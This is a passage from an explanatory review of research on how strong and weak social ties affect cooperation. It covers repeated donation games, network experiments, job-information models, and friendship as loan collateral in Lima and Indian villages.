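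| Xu and colleagues (2014) | Between people with many shared friends | Giving only | Added up | Very strong | Large increase |
| Buesser and colleagues | Random, or between frequent co-authors | Payoffs, and copying under one rule | Added up | Strong | Little change |

Differences in the strength of selection also limit how far we can compare these studies. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) concludes that results under strong and weak selection are not comparable, because the same network can have opposite effects on the same game. Allen and colleagues' simulations matched their weak-selection formula when cooperating reduced a person's score by up to 2.5 percent, far less than the score differences that determine whom people copy in Xu and colleagues' model.

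Despite these differences, Allen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that cooperation does well when two people put each other first. In their models, the researchers decide who has such a partner, whereas players in the experiment reported in *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* could build strong ties themselves.

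## Lasting relationships and the choice of partners

In the copying models, a close friendship between Ana and Ben helps cooperation because each imitates the other. Real friends also have other reasons to cooperate. Ana will probably need Ben's help again, and if she lets him down today, he may not help her later. If he keeps letting her down, she can spend her time with somebody else.

### When future help outweighs today's saving

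Suppose Ana and Ben play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *w* that they will play again. Each cooperates as long as the other does. If Ana defects once, she saves the cost *c*. If they meet again, Ben withholds his help and she loses *b*. Her expected loss is *wb*, so defecting does not pay if *wb* is at least *c*:

*w* ≥ *c*/*b*

The condition is the same if Ben never forgives her. Two people who always cooperate can each expect

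(*b* − *c*) + *w*(*b* − *c*) + *w*²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*)

If Ana defects instead, she gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which again simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of meeting again must be at least one in three. A weak tie with a chance of 0.2 does not meet this threshold, but a strong tie with a chance of 0.9 does.

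| | Weak tie (*w* = 0.2) | Strong tie (*w* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 1.25 | 10 |
| Payoff if both always cooperate | 2.5 | 20 |
| Payoff from defecting | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest *b*/*c* at which cooperation pays | 5 | 1.11 |

The number of contacts no longer matters, because Ana can help Ben and refuse to help someone else. The tie's length doesn't matter either, as long as only the two people involved react to a defection. Of the components of tie strength, the condition requires only regular contact, so it holds equally well for a neighbour Ana dislikes but sees every day.

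Meeting again makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Ben always defects, Ana's best reply is to defect too, however often they meet. Still, *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* cites several experiments in which people cooperated more when they played the same partner repeatedly.

People must also remember how a partner behaved. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperation* describes simulations in which players sometimes forgot the previous round and had to rely on earlier ones. Forgetting reduced the spread of cooperation, but less so when players concentrated their contact on fewer partners.

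### Ties that last because they are valuable

Long relationships can result from cooperation as well as cause it, because people who can choose their partners stay with those who treat them well.

Melamed and Simpson (2016), in *Strong ties promote the evolution of cooperation in dynamic networks*, argued that people keep valuable ties longer, and that they cooperate more the longer a tie lasts. They tested this in a simulation, under a variety of starting conditions, and then in a laboratory experiment. In both, more valuable ties produced more cooperation, partly or wholly because they lasted longer.

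Melamed and Simpson measured tie strength by duration, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Where people are free to leave, a tie may have lasted because both partners were cooperating. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* found this reverse effect in another experiment. Participants with a prosocial orientation, meaning they cared about other people's payoffs, kept their ties longer because they cooperated more often, and the longer ties brought them higher earnings. Most likely, cooperation preserves a tie, and the prospect of keeping the tie encourages more cooperation.

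There is better evidence that a tie's value affects behaviour. In an experiment with 1,080 people, *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022) found that participants made more costly efforts to cooperate with wealthier partners in order to keep those connections. They were also more likely to seek out wealthier partners. Help that people give to protect a valuable tie may therefore go mainly to those who already have the most.

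### A cooperative elite

In *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* (2019), Edoardo Gallo and colleagues let players decide which ties to strengthen. They divided 384 students in Singapore into groups of 12 that played at least 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone started without ties. Players could propose ties at no cost and end them without the other person's consent. They could see the last three choices of anyone they had a tie with, and in each round they had to make the same choice with all their partners.

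The strength of a tie multiplied the payoffs, so a strong tie meant higher stakes.

| Points per round | Weak tie | Medium tie | Strong tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 6 each | 12 each |
| One defects | 5 for the defector, −5 for the cooperator | 10 and −10 | 20 and −20 |
| Both defect | −3 each | −6 each | −12 each |

In some groups all ties were weak. In others, two players could agree after three rounds together to make their tie medium, or to make it strong. The remaining groups had all three levels, and players had to spend three rounds at each level before moving up.

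Multiplying all the payoffs leaves the ratio of benefit to cost unchanged, so two people must be just as likely to meet again for cooperation to last. But it makes a good partner harder to replace. Someone who defects on a weak tie with a cooperator gains 2 points and, if the partner leaves, may find another cooperator straight away. Defecting on a strong tie gains 8 points, but even if the defector replaces the partner immediately, the next three rounds earn 3 points each instead of 12, a loss of 27.

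Players who could turn a weak tie directly into a strong one strengthened fewer ties and were quicker to drop weak ties to defectors. Gallo and colleagues classed players as elite if more than 80 percent of their ties were medium or strong. The figures below are averages per group.

| Ties available | Elite players out of 12 | Ties within the elite | Share of elite payoffs earned within the elite |
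|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and medium | 4.8 | 9.3 | 47% |
| Weak and strong | 7.9 | 23.4 | 81% |
| Weak, medium and strong | 4.2 | 5.7 | 41% |

Eight people can have at most 28 ties with one another, so in the groups with weak and strong ties, nearly every pair in the elite had a tie. The four or so players left out were less cooperative, had mostly weak ties and earned little. The gap in payoffs between them and the elite was larger than in the other groups.

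Total payoffs were four to five times as high as in groups with only weak ties, three times as high as with medium ties, and twice as high as with all three levels. These figures exaggerate the benefit of cooperation, because two people who cooperate on a strong tie earn four times as much as on a weak one for the same behavior.

The effect on cooperation is less certain. A test across all four versions found no significant difference, but in direct comparisons players cooperated more in the version with weak and strong ties than in those with only weak ties or with weak and medium ties. Each version had only eight groups. Replacement costs cannot fully explain the pattern, because losing a strong tie cost even more, 45 points, in the groups with three levels, yet no large elite formed there.

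The groups were about equally cooperative at the start, so the opportunity to form strong ties probably caused the later differences. Within each group, cooperation usually came first, because players tended to strengthen ties only with people who had been cooperating. Pairs with a strong tie then became more cooperative, but only in the groups that could move straight from weak to strong. The experiment therefore supports both the idea that cooperation leads to strong ties and the idea that strong ties increase cooperation. The players were anonymous and had no chance to become friends, so this evidence applies only to ties that are strong in the sense of having higher stakes.

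### Partners who cannot leave

People can choose their friends more easily than their relatives or colleagues. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, tested whether people's freedom to change some ties affects cooperation in the ties they cannot change.

The researchers recruited 334 students for 20 networks of 12 to 24 people. A player who cooperated lost 50 units and the partner gained 100. Players could decide separately for each contact. Every network played 12 rounds under each of three conditions, in random order. In one condition, all ties were fixed. In another, players could replace one partner after every three rounds. In the mixed condition, the researchers randomly fixed about half of the ties and told players which ones. In half of the networks, players choosing a new partner could also see how often each candidate had cooperated.

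| Cooperation in the last three rounds | Without reputations | With reputations |
|---|---|---|
| All ties changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Mixed | 86% | 90% |
| All ties fixed | 70% | 73% |

Cooperation remained common even when all ties were fixed, although the benefit was only twice the cost and players started with more than four contacts on average. Players here could return each favour individually, as in the repeated game between Ana and Ben, whereas those in the earlier fixed-network experiments had to treat all their contacts alike.

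In the mixed condition, players cooperated 88.5 percent of the time on changeable ties and 81.1 percent on fixed ones. The rate on changeable ties may be high partly because players had dropped the defectors. Players could not drop defectors on fixed ties, yet cooperation there was still significantly higher than in networks with only fixed ties. Since the researchers chose the fixed ties at random, the freedom to change other ties must have caused this difference.

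Reputation does not explain this effect, which was about as large when players could not see one another's records. The reputation figures also need caution, because cooperation was slightly higher even in networks where all ties were fixed and players never saw any records. Harrell and colleagues concluded that cooperation spilled over from the changeable ties to the fixed ones. Cooperation rose on both kinds of tie just after players had an opportunity to switch partners. People who had just lost a partner also cooperated more with everyone else, but only in the next round.

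The experiment did not vary tie strength. The fixed ties were stronger in one respect, because they were certain to last until the end of the condition. Yet people cooperated more when either partner could end the tie. A shared future seems to encourage cooperation more when it depends on how people behave.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* also suggests that people in changing networks do more than copy one another. When ties were relatively fixed, both cooperation and selfishness spread between contacts. When ties could change more easily, selfishness still spread, but people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their contacts did, as we would expect if they wanted to attract and keep partners. Harrell and colleagues, however, found that people cooperated more if their contacts' contacts had cooperated two rounds earlier, so the experimental results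 conflict on how far cooperation spreads by example.

Too much freedom to change partners can reduce cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports experiments with 1,529 people in 90 networks, in which cooperation was highest when ties changed at a moderate rate. This fits the repeated-game argument, since partners who are about to separate have little future cooperation to lose.

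### When friends put each other before the group

In 1996 Andreas Flache and Michael Macy argued that close friendships can undermine cooperation in a group, an effect they called the weakness of strong ties. According to an older theory, cohesive groups persuade members to do their share by giving approval to those who contribute. Flache and Macy pointed out that friends can also give approval in return for approval.

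Suppose Ana, Ben and their three friends share a garden, and Ben skips his turn to weed it. Ana could be cool towards him until he does his share, but he might be cool towards her in return. If his weeding is worth 0.4 to her and his friendship is worth 1, she has more to lose than to gain by risking the friendship. She stays friendly, as do the others, and nobody weeds the garden.

In Flache and Macy's simulations, people learned by trial and error. They became more likely to repeat an action if the outcome satisfied them, and less likely if it disappointed them. Two people who happen to approve of each other both benefit at once, so they do it again. A joint project may satisfy people only when many contribute at the same time. If each person acts with a probability of 50 percent, both members of a pair act 25 percent of the time, but all members of a group of five act only about 3 percent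 of the time. Pairs therefore learned to cooperate faster than groups, and people used their approval to maintain friendships instead of rewarding work for the group.

Flache later used game theory to show that people who calculate their interests rationally, rather than learning by trial and error, may also sacrifice the common good to protect their friendships, particularly when the outcome of the group's task is uncertain.

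The strong ties in this model support cooperation between pairs of friends, as the repeated game predicts, but that cooperation harms the group. This could be another reason why the close-knit groups of Boston's West End failed to organise, although nobody recorded whether residents avoided putting pressure on friends who stayed at home. Flache and Macy's argument rests on models, and the experiments on changeable ties do not test it, because players in them played only pairwise games and had no common project.

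### Mutual acquaintances

Friends can also enforce cooperation with other people if someone who cheats a stranger has to answer to a mutual acquaintance. Zhang and Elsner (2019) modelled this situation in *Social leverage, a core mechanism of cooperation*.

Suppose Ella introduces Ana to Farid, and the chance that Ana and Farid will deal with each other again is only 0.2. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Ana saves 1 by defecting and loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average if Farid later refuses to help her. But her chance of dealing with Ella again is 0.9. If Ella also refuses to help her next time, Ana's expected loss rises by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, to 3.3, which is more than she saves by defecting.

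Farid has less to lose, because his tie to Ella is weak. If he has a 0.2 chance of meeting each of the two women again, his expected loss from defecting is 1.2, still more than the 1 he would save. Two weak ties can therefore support cooperation that neither could support alone. Zhang and Elsner found that even weak ties to a common acquaintance can support cooperation if people care enough about the future.

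However, people can refuse to deal with a cheat only if they know about the cheating. Suppose Ana deals with one of two friends in each round, and both refuse to deal with her as soon as she cheats either of them. She does better to cooperate if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. If only the victim knows, Ana can still cheat the other friend in the next round, so the chance of another round must be at least 0.58 for cooperation to be the better choice. Zhang and Elsner associate the first case with strong ties, through which people observe one another's behaviour, and the second with weak ties.

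An acquaintance can also support cooperation by choosing whom to introduce. Suppose a share *a* of all encounters come through acquaintances who always match cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors, while the rest are random. Cooperators then receive help more often than defectors by *a*. This is worth *ab* to them, so they do better than defectors if *a* is greater than *c*/*b*. The threshold is one in three, as in the repeated game, even though these people may never meet again. But this result requires acquaintances who know how everyone behaves and never recommend a defector to a cooperator.

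Zhang and Elsner use the Silk Road between the seventh and ninth centuries as a historical example. Chinese and Sogdian merchants there bartered in remote areas without a common currency or a court to appeal to. Buyers could not easily judge the quality of silk on the spot. Contracts usually involved two or three witnesses and two or three guarantors, so a merchant who cheated risked losing several relationships. Some lenders rely on mutual acquaintances in a similar way.

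These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its effect. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* tested a related theory, the Raub and Weesie model, in the laboratory and did not find the increase in cooperation that the model predicts.

For this kind of enforcement, a tie's length matters as well as its strength. Before the introduction, Ella and Farid had no contacts in common, so nobody else would have punished either of them for cheating the other. This lack of mutual contacts made their tie useful for news but less secure for favours. If Ana and Farid stay in touch, all three gain some protection, but Ella's tie to Farid is no longer a bridge.

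### Pressure from people further away

Ella can react only to what she hears about Ana, but people may also behave differently because they belong to a community that watches them. María Pereda and Gabrielle Muller modelled this in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, where 1,000 simulated players still copy one another but social pressure changes their payoffs.

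Cooperators in the model can become vigilant, and defectors gain less by exploiting someone surrounded by vigilant people. Direct contacts have full influence, and the influence halves with each further step, down to an eighth at four steps. For example, suppose the temptation *T* is 1.8 and mutual cooperation yields 1. If half of Ana's direct contacts are vigilant, a defector who exploits her gets 1.4. If half of the people two steps away are also vigilant and their influence counts, the defector gets 1.2.

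Vigilance spreads like a complex contagion, because cooperators become vigilant only if the pressure around them reaches a threshold. In random networks with four contacts per person and a threshold of 0.3, cooperation collapsed at a *T* of about 1.3 when only direct contacts had influence. It collapsed at about 1.7 when influence reached two steps and at about 1.9 when it reached three. With four steps, about 40 percent of players still cooperated at a *T* of 2, the highest value tested. Extending the reach of influence helped much less in random networks with 16 contacts per person, where cooperation collapsed by a *T* of 1.4 however far influence reached.

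A longer reach helped because each additional circle of people added to the total pressure. When Pereda and Muller averaged the influence instead of adding it up, a longer reach made almost no difference. The result therefore depends on whether people feel more pressure when more distant people are watching, or divide the same concern among a larger audience.

Cooperation also depends on who is watching. Pereda and Muller compared networks in which players' contacts also watched them with networks in which a separate, random set of people did. With four contacts each, influence over four steps, a threshold of 0.2 and a *T* of 2, about 73 percent of players cooperated when their contacts watched them, and almost none did when the watchers were a separate group. When the same people both watch and play, vigilant cooperators form clusters in which they protect one another.

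The two sets of ties do not have to match exactly. Pereda and Muller also used records of doctors in four Illinois towns, with friendships as the ties for the game and requests for professional advice as the ties for watching. At a *T* of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.3, extending the reach of influence from one step to four raised simulated cooperation from 2 to 28 percent in Bloomington and from 10 to 40 percent in Galesburg. The doctors did not play the game, and watching others did not reduce the simulated players' payoffs. If it had, the players would have had a reason to let others do the watching.

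## Sharing job tips, favours and money

Someone who hears of a single vacancy can usually help only one friend to fill it, and a van lent to one neighbour cannot be lent to another at the same time. The donation game has no such limit, because a cooperator can always help one more contact by giving up the same amount of payoff again.

### Who gets the job tip

*A Combinatorial Optimization Model for Transmission of Job Information through Contact Networks* (Boorman, 1975) treats the choice between strong and weak ties as a game. People have limited time for their contacts, and a strong tie takes more of it than a weak one. But someone who hears of a vacancy tells an unemployed strong contact if there is one, and a weak contact only if there isn't. People choose their ties to maximise their chance of finding a new job if they lose the one they have.

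In a small numerical example, everyone has time for ten weak ties, two strong ties, or one strong tie and five weak ones. Anyone with a job has a 20 percent chance of hearing about a vacancy, and chooses at random whom to tell when contacts have an equal claim to it. Contacts lose their jobs independently. The table gives the chance that Ella gets at least one tip after losing her job.

| | 5% unemployed | 80% unemployed |
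|---|---|---|
| Everyone has ten weak ties | 81% | 4.9% |
| Ella alone swaps five of them for a strong tie | 65% | 6.4% |
| Everyone has two strong ties | 34% | 4.7% |
| Ella alone swaps one of them for five weak ties | 68% | 3.2% |

When unemployment is low, few people compete for each tip, so having priority helps little. A strong contact has a 19 percent chance of sending Ella a tip, compared with 15 percent for a weak one, but takes up five times as much time.

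At 80 percent unemployment, a weak contact with a tip has about eight unemployed people to choose from, so Ella gets it about one time in eight. A strong contact would always give it to her, so she, like everybody else, is better off with a strong tie. Once everyone has two strong ties, nobody gains by being the only one to switch back to weak ties, because Ella's new acquaintances would have a tip to spare for her only when both of their close friends had jobs, which happens 4 percent of the time.

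Yet everyone is then slightly worse off than when they all had ten weak ties. When a person has only two contacts, it is more likely that neither needs the job and the tip is wasted.

Boorman found the same pattern in the two extreme cases. When the chance of losing a job is very low, networks with only weak ties are stable and are the only Pareto-optimal ones, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. When the chance is close to 1, networks with only strong ties are stable and networks with only weak ties are not. The stable outcome is then no longer Pareto optimal, and as in a prisoner's dilemma, people who each protect themselves can all end up worse off.

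Few labour markets come close to the second extreme, so the result is of little use for understanding an ordinary recession. The assumption that people tell their friends first is more realistic. In an experiment using an imagined situation, people were more likely to say they would pass job information to friends than to acquaintances. However, this preference is weaker than the strict priority in Boorman's model.

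### When a close friend is out of work too

In *Explaining the Black/White Employment Gap*, Zenou (2011) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about hard times. The model divides people into permanent pairs, such as relatives or best friends. At any moment, each person is with either their partner or a weak tie, a random person from the rest of the population. Only people with jobs hear of vacancies, and they tell whoever they are with. An unemployed person whose partner is also unemployed can therefore find work only through a weak tie.

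Let *s* be the share of time people spend with weak ties, and let *r* be the rate at which they lose jobs divided by the rate at which employed people hear of vacancies. Zenou's formula for the long-run employment rate then becomes

[√(1 + 4*r*(1 − *s*)) − 2*r* + 2*s* − 1] / (2*s*)

If vacancies come up five times as often as job losses, *r* is 0.2, and the model gives these results:

| Time spent with weak ties | Employment rate | Pairs with both unemployed |
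|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 35% |
| 20% | 70% | 18% |
| 50% | 78% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |

Below about 3.4 percent, everyone eventually ends up unemployed, because too few pairs escape unemployment once both partners are out of work. Weak ties help on balance because a new acquaintance may have a job when the partner doesn't. This benefit outweighs the drawback that time with a random acquaintance is time away from a partner who may have a job.

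Zenou also let people choose how to divide their time, and found that they spend more of it with weak ties when jobs disappear faster. In Boorman's model, job seekers turn to strong ties instead. Zenou assumes that acquaintances pass on tips as readily as close friends do, whereas Boorman assumes that they help their own close friends first. Which model fits better depends on whether the main danger is that close friends are out of work at the same time or that acquaintances give their tips to someone else.

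In *A Dynamic Model of Weak and Strong Ties in the Labor Market*, Zenou (2015) later allowed unemployed people to hear of vacancies directly from employers. Employment then rose with the time spent with weak ties in some cases but not all. The stronger result in the earlier version therefore depends partly on the assumption that people hear of vacancies only through their contacts.

The 2011 paper applied the model to the United States, where 80.1 percent of white people aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2008, compared with 73.9 percent of Black people. In the model, discrimination means that Black workers hear of fewer vacancies. If their close ties are all to other Black people and they rarely meet white acquaintances, more of them get stuck in pairs where neither has a job. Zenou did not fit the model to data, so the model describes a possible cause of the gap but does not show how much of it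 that cause explains.

### Sharing in poor communities

In the 1983 review, Granovetter discussed Boorman's result alongside the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's argument that a peasant who might starve if the crop fails is under pressure to depend on one or two strong protectors, while someone with savings is freer to explore. Consistent with this, people in Granovetter's own survey who had found their jobs through strong ties were far more likely to have been unemployed beforehand, perhaps because those in urgent need turned to the people most willing to help. People also turn to strong ties in emergencies outside the job market. In a Toronto study by Barry Wellman, people relied on 56 percent of their closest contacts in an emergency, but only 16 percent of their sixth-closest.

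Two anthropologists described whole communities that lived this way. Carol Stack studied a poor Black neighbourhood in a midwestern American city, where families traded food stamps, rent money, furniture and child care. Larissa Lomnitz studied a shantytown on the edge of Mexico City, where neighbours' exchange of favours gave everyone a minimum of economic security. Both found, apparently without knowing of each other's work, that people who shared reliably came to treat one another as relatives, which led to more sharing.

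Stack and Lomnitz presented these networks as sensible responses to poverty. Granovetter added that they may have a hidden drawback. If people put nearly all their social energy into strong ties, the community breaks up into closed circles whose members miss the news and opportunities that weak ties bring. He suggested that this might be one more reason poverty perpetuates itself and social services have trouble reaching the people they are meant for.

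This was only a suggestion, and other research in the same review complicates it. Ericksen and Yancey surveyed 1,780 adults in the Philadelphia area and found that people who got their jobs through weak ties earned more than others if they were well educated, but less if they were poorly educated. Granovetter's explanation was that poor people's acquaintances are often friends of their friends and relatives, so these weak ties are not bridges. Nan Lin and colleagues found that weak ties led men in upstate New York to better jobs only when the contact held a high position. If this is right, simply adding acquaintances would do little for the people Stack and Lomnitz described.

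Later figures confirm that people in poor neighbourhoods rely heavily on contacts. *Job Information Networks, Neighborhood Effects, and Inequality* (Ioannides and Loury, 2004) cites a study of American workers with no more than twelve years of schooling. These workers found about 73 percent of their jobs through informal methods in neighbourhoods where at least 40 percent of people were poor, compared with 52 percent where fewer than 20 percent were poor. Those who used informal methods also earned less. The figures don't separate close friends from acquaintances, so they cannot show which kind of tie is responsible.

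*Job Search Through Weak and Strong Ties* (2017) uses survey data from Indonesia and counts family and friends as strong ties and a person's ethnic group as weak ones. People were more likely to search through strong ties when their ethnic group in the city was either very small or very large. A very small group has few members to ask, and a very large one may have too many people competing for the same vacancies, much like the queue in Boorman's model.

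### Friendship as collateral

A job tip is gone once somebody has used it, but someone who lends a van hopes to get it back, and so has to judge whether the borrower can be trusted. Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) argue in *Trust and Social Collateral* that a relationship can secure a loan as a house secures a mortgage, because a borrower who defaults loses the relationship.

In one model, the strength of a tie is its value to the two people it connects. Suppose Lena wants to borrow Marco's scooter, and their friendship is worth £200 to her. If she sold the scooter instead of returning it, she would lose his friendship, so he can safely lend her a scooter worth up to £200.

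Lena and Marco also have a mutual friend, Nadia. Her friendship with Lena is worth £300 and her friendship with Marco £400. Nadia can vouch for Lena by promising to compensate Marco if the scooter disappears, and Lena promises to repay Nadia. Lena would rather pay Nadia up to £300 than lose her, and Nadia would rather pass that money on than lose Marco. The route through Nadia therefore raises the borrowing limit by £300, the value of its weakest tie, to £500.

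Lena can borrow from Marco even if they do not know each other. If they also share a second friend, Omar, whose friendships with them are worth £200 and £100, she can borrow up to £400, with £300 through Nadia and £100 through Omar.

Only chains of ties that lead to the lender can secure a loan. Lena's friendship with her cousin Petra, who doesn't know Marco, wouldn't protect him. Lena could promise to pay Petra a large sum if she failed to return the scooter, which would give Lena a good reason to return it. But she and Petra could agree to sell the scooter and share the money, leaving Marco with nothing.

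In general, the limit equals the maximum flow from borrower to lender, which is the largest amount that could pass through the network between them if no tie carried more than its value. This equals the smallest total value of ties that would have to be cut to separate the two people. In the case with a £500 limit, Lena would lose ties worth £500 if she cheated alone, and she and Nadia would lose ties worth £600 if they cheated Marco together. Either plan would be profitable only if the scooter were worth more than the ties lost.

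Karlan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 at once to get a ship out of an Amsterdam yard. A banker he knew in London asked a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard. The shipowner had no connection with the Amsterdam bank, but he borrowed against two relationships, his own with the London banker and the London banker's with the Amsterdam bank.

Suppose each close friendship in the ten-person network is worth £100 and the tie between Ella and Farid is worth £10. Ana can borrow up to £400 from Ben, with £100 secured by their own friendship and £100 each by Carla, Dev and Ella. She can borrow no more than £10 from Farid or any of his friends, because every route to them crosses the same weak tie. If Ella and Farid were a devoted brother and sister, that limit would rise to £100. A strong bridge can therefore support a sizeable loan, though a smaller one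 than a close-knit group can.

### Large loans and small favours

The same calculation explains why sociologists have disagreed about which networks are best. James Coleman praised dense ones, in which people's contacts know each other, because they make it easy to punish cheats. Granovetter and Ronald Burt praised loose ones, which reach more people. Karlan and colleagues compare two people who each have four routes to others, with every tie worth 1:

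| | Four contacts who are strangers | Two contacts who know each other |
|---|---|---|
| Possible lenders of something worth 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Possible lenders of something worth 2 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who mostly needs advice, information or a borrowed ladder is better off with a loose network, because such favours require little trust and a larger circle is more likely to have what they need. Borrowing a car takes more trust, so a dense network is more useful for that. Coleman's example of a dense network was the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where dealers handed over valuable stones within a tight community of family and religious ties, and a dealer who stole one would have lost his ties to nearly everyone he knew.

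The comparison holds the number of routes constant, but in this model an extra tie never lowers anybody's borrowing limit. If the four strangers became friends, the person in the middle would still have four lenders and could borrow more from each. Loose networks are therefore better for small favours only if people have to choose between knowing more people and knowing a few well-connected people, as they do when time is short.

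Karlan and colleagues extend the argument to job recommendations, where an employer has to trust the recommender. A poor candidate could get a glowing letter from a friend through bribery or kindness. The letter is credible only if the recommender's relationships with the employer are worth more than the candidate would gain from the job. Karlan and colleagues predict that weak ties will be more useful for jobs that require little skill, and strong ties in a dense network for highly skilled jobs.

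Some evidence fits the prediction. In Granovetter's survey, contacts had led to fewer than half of the jobs paying under $10,000 a year but to more than three-quarters of those paying over $25,000. However, those contacts included weak ties, and Ericksen and Yancey found that weak ties helped educated workers but not uneducated ones, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. News and recommendations probably matter to different degrees in different jobs, and few data sets separate their effects.

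### Loans in two Lima shantytowns

Karlan and colleagues tested the collateral model with a 2005 survey of 299 households in two poor communities on the northern edge of Lima. Heads of household and their spouses each named up to ten people in the community with whom they spent the most time, and reported whom they had borrowed money from in the past year. Nearly half of the households had borrowed in this way. The 254 loans averaged about $23, and a typical household earned less than $300 a month.

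The researchers examined which of their contacts borrowers had turned to, rather than how much they borrowed, which also depends on how much they need. They measured the strength of a tie by time spent together and divided ties into thirds by strength. They then counted the direct tie between two people and any routes through one common contact, and classed each route by its weaker tie.

Each additional strong route to a contact made the borrower about 2.7 times as likely to choose that person as a lender. An additional medium route made the choice 1.44 times as likely, and an additional weak route had no clear effect. Contacts with above-average direct and indirect connections to the borrower made 42 percent of all loans, while contacts who were below average on both made 14.5 percent.

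The model also predicts that a route through a mutual friend is as useful as a direct tie of the same strength. When the researchers estimated the two separately, a direct strong tie multiplied the chance of a loan by about 3.7 and an indirect strong route by about 2.2. This difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few loans to rule out a large difference. The weakest-tie rule predicts that replacing the stronger tie in a chain with an even stronger one has no effect. The researchers detected none, but this estimate was also imprecise.

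Karlan and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing may cause people to spend time together, rather than the reverse. People may also lend to close friends out of affection, with no thought of collateral. The weakest-tie result is some evidence against this second explanation, since there is no particular reason to expect affection to follow that rule.

An experiment with microfinance borrowers gives better evidence that social contact affects repayment. Encouraging borrowers to spend time together reduced defaults, even though each was responsible only for their own loan. The lender arranged this contact, so it cannot have been a result of the borrowing. The experiment doesn't show whether borrowers repaid because they feared losing a friend or because they had someone to help them through a bad month.

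### Favours backed by a shared contact

Karlan and colleagues assume that a broken promise ends a friendship. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, asked when people would really carry out the threat to end one. They studied pairs who meet too rarely to keep up an exchange of favours on their own, so the exchange lasts only if each person fears losing several relationships at once.

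Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all exchange favours over weak ties like Farid's in the earlier example. The risk of losing one such tie is not enough to make someone help, but the risk of losing two is. If Ana refuses to help Ben and their exchange ends, she has only her tie to Carla left. Carla can see that Ana now has too little to lose, so she stops helping Ana as well. Ben and Carla do not have to be vindictive to punish Ana in this way, and they have no reason to forgive her, because they can no longer count on her.

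The same threat works on a large ring where everyone has two contacts, but one broken tie then leads to the loss of all the others. The two people who shared the tie have only one relationship left each, so their remaining contacts stop trusting them too. This collapse continues around the whole ring, whereas in a triangle it stops after three people.

Jackson and colleagues show that if punishments stay local and people cannot be tempted to renegotiate them afterwards, every tie must be supported, meaning that any two people who exchange favours have at least one friend in common. When everyone is in the same position, the resulting network is a "social quilt", made of groups in which everyone knows everyone, joined without forming larger loops.

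Support is a weaker requirement than high clustering. Someone who belongs to two separate triangles has four contacts, and only two of the six pairs among them know each other, so their clustering is a third. Yet all four ties are supported. People can therefore belong to several groups, and carry news between them, without losing the security of a shared contact. The theory does rule out an exchange of large favours across a lone bridge, such as Ella's tie to Farid, unless the two people meet often enough to enforce it themselves.

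Jackson and colleagues found high levels of support in the favour-exchange networks of 75 villages in rural India. This agrees with the theory but doesn't prove it, because people also meet new friends through old ones, which produces shared contacts whether or not anyone needs them for enforcement.

Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy tested enforcement more directly in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, by having people in 34 Indian villages play high-stakes games. They chose partners at random, and also decided at random whether an outside authority would enforce the partners' agreements. Without enforcement, pairs who were close in the village network still cooperated, but distant pairs did not. Since people hadn't picked their partners, the result cannot come from cooperative people seeking each other out, though people who are close in a network may also be alike in other ways.

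People also cooperated more without enforcement when their partner was more central, meaning better connected in the village as a whole. But *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement* explains why a large gap in centrality can reduce cooperation. A less central person can do little damage to a central one by complaining or refusing future favours, so the central person is tempted not to help. The less central person expects this, so they have less reason to help too.

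Distant pairs can still cooperate if a well-connected person watches over them. In *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions*, Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy (2015) ran trust games in 40 Indian villages, some of them with a third villager who could punish cheating. Replacing a punisher at the 25th percentile of centrality with one at the 75th raised efficiency by 21 percent. The researchers attributed two-fifths of this gain to information and three-fifths to enforcement. A well-connected person can tell others who cheated and impose a penalty that people take seriously. Such a person plays the same role for a distant pair as the shared contact does in a social quilt.

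### Generosity at a distance

Unlike these models, a 2015 computer simulation let generosity fade gradually with distance. Each player had up to four levels of generosity, one for direct contacts and the others for people two, three and four steps away. Players met in pairs, and each decided how much of a possible favour to give. At the end of each round, they copied the player with the highest payoff in their surroundings. Nobody remembered past partners or knew their reputations.

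Across 30,000 runs with varying settings, players ended up giving 75 percent of the maximum to direct contacts, 41 percent to people two steps away, 24 percent at three steps and 19 percent at four. No rule required them to favour closer contacts.

The researchers varied two distances separately, how far away players could meet partners and how far away they could find someone to copy. Letting people copy from further away made a large difference:

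| Average giving to people who are | Copying direct contacts only | Copying up to two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts | 57% | 80% |
| Two steps away | 16% | 49% |
| Three steps away | 12% | 25% |
| Four steps away | 11% | 18% |

If Ana gives nothing to people two steps away, she keeps what she would have given them and does well, so her direct contacts copy her. This does her no harm, because they still give to their own direct contacts, including her. But if the people she refused can copy her too, they stop giving to people two steps away, including Ana.

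Letting people meet partners one step further away reduced total payoffs by about as much as an extra step of copying raised them. People did not become much less generous, since giving to direct contacts fell by only about one percentage point and giving at two and three steps rose slightly. Payoffs probably fell mainly because the simulation picked a distance at random before each meeting. When the range grew from one step to four, only a quarter of meetings were still with direct contacts, and the rest were with people who received less.

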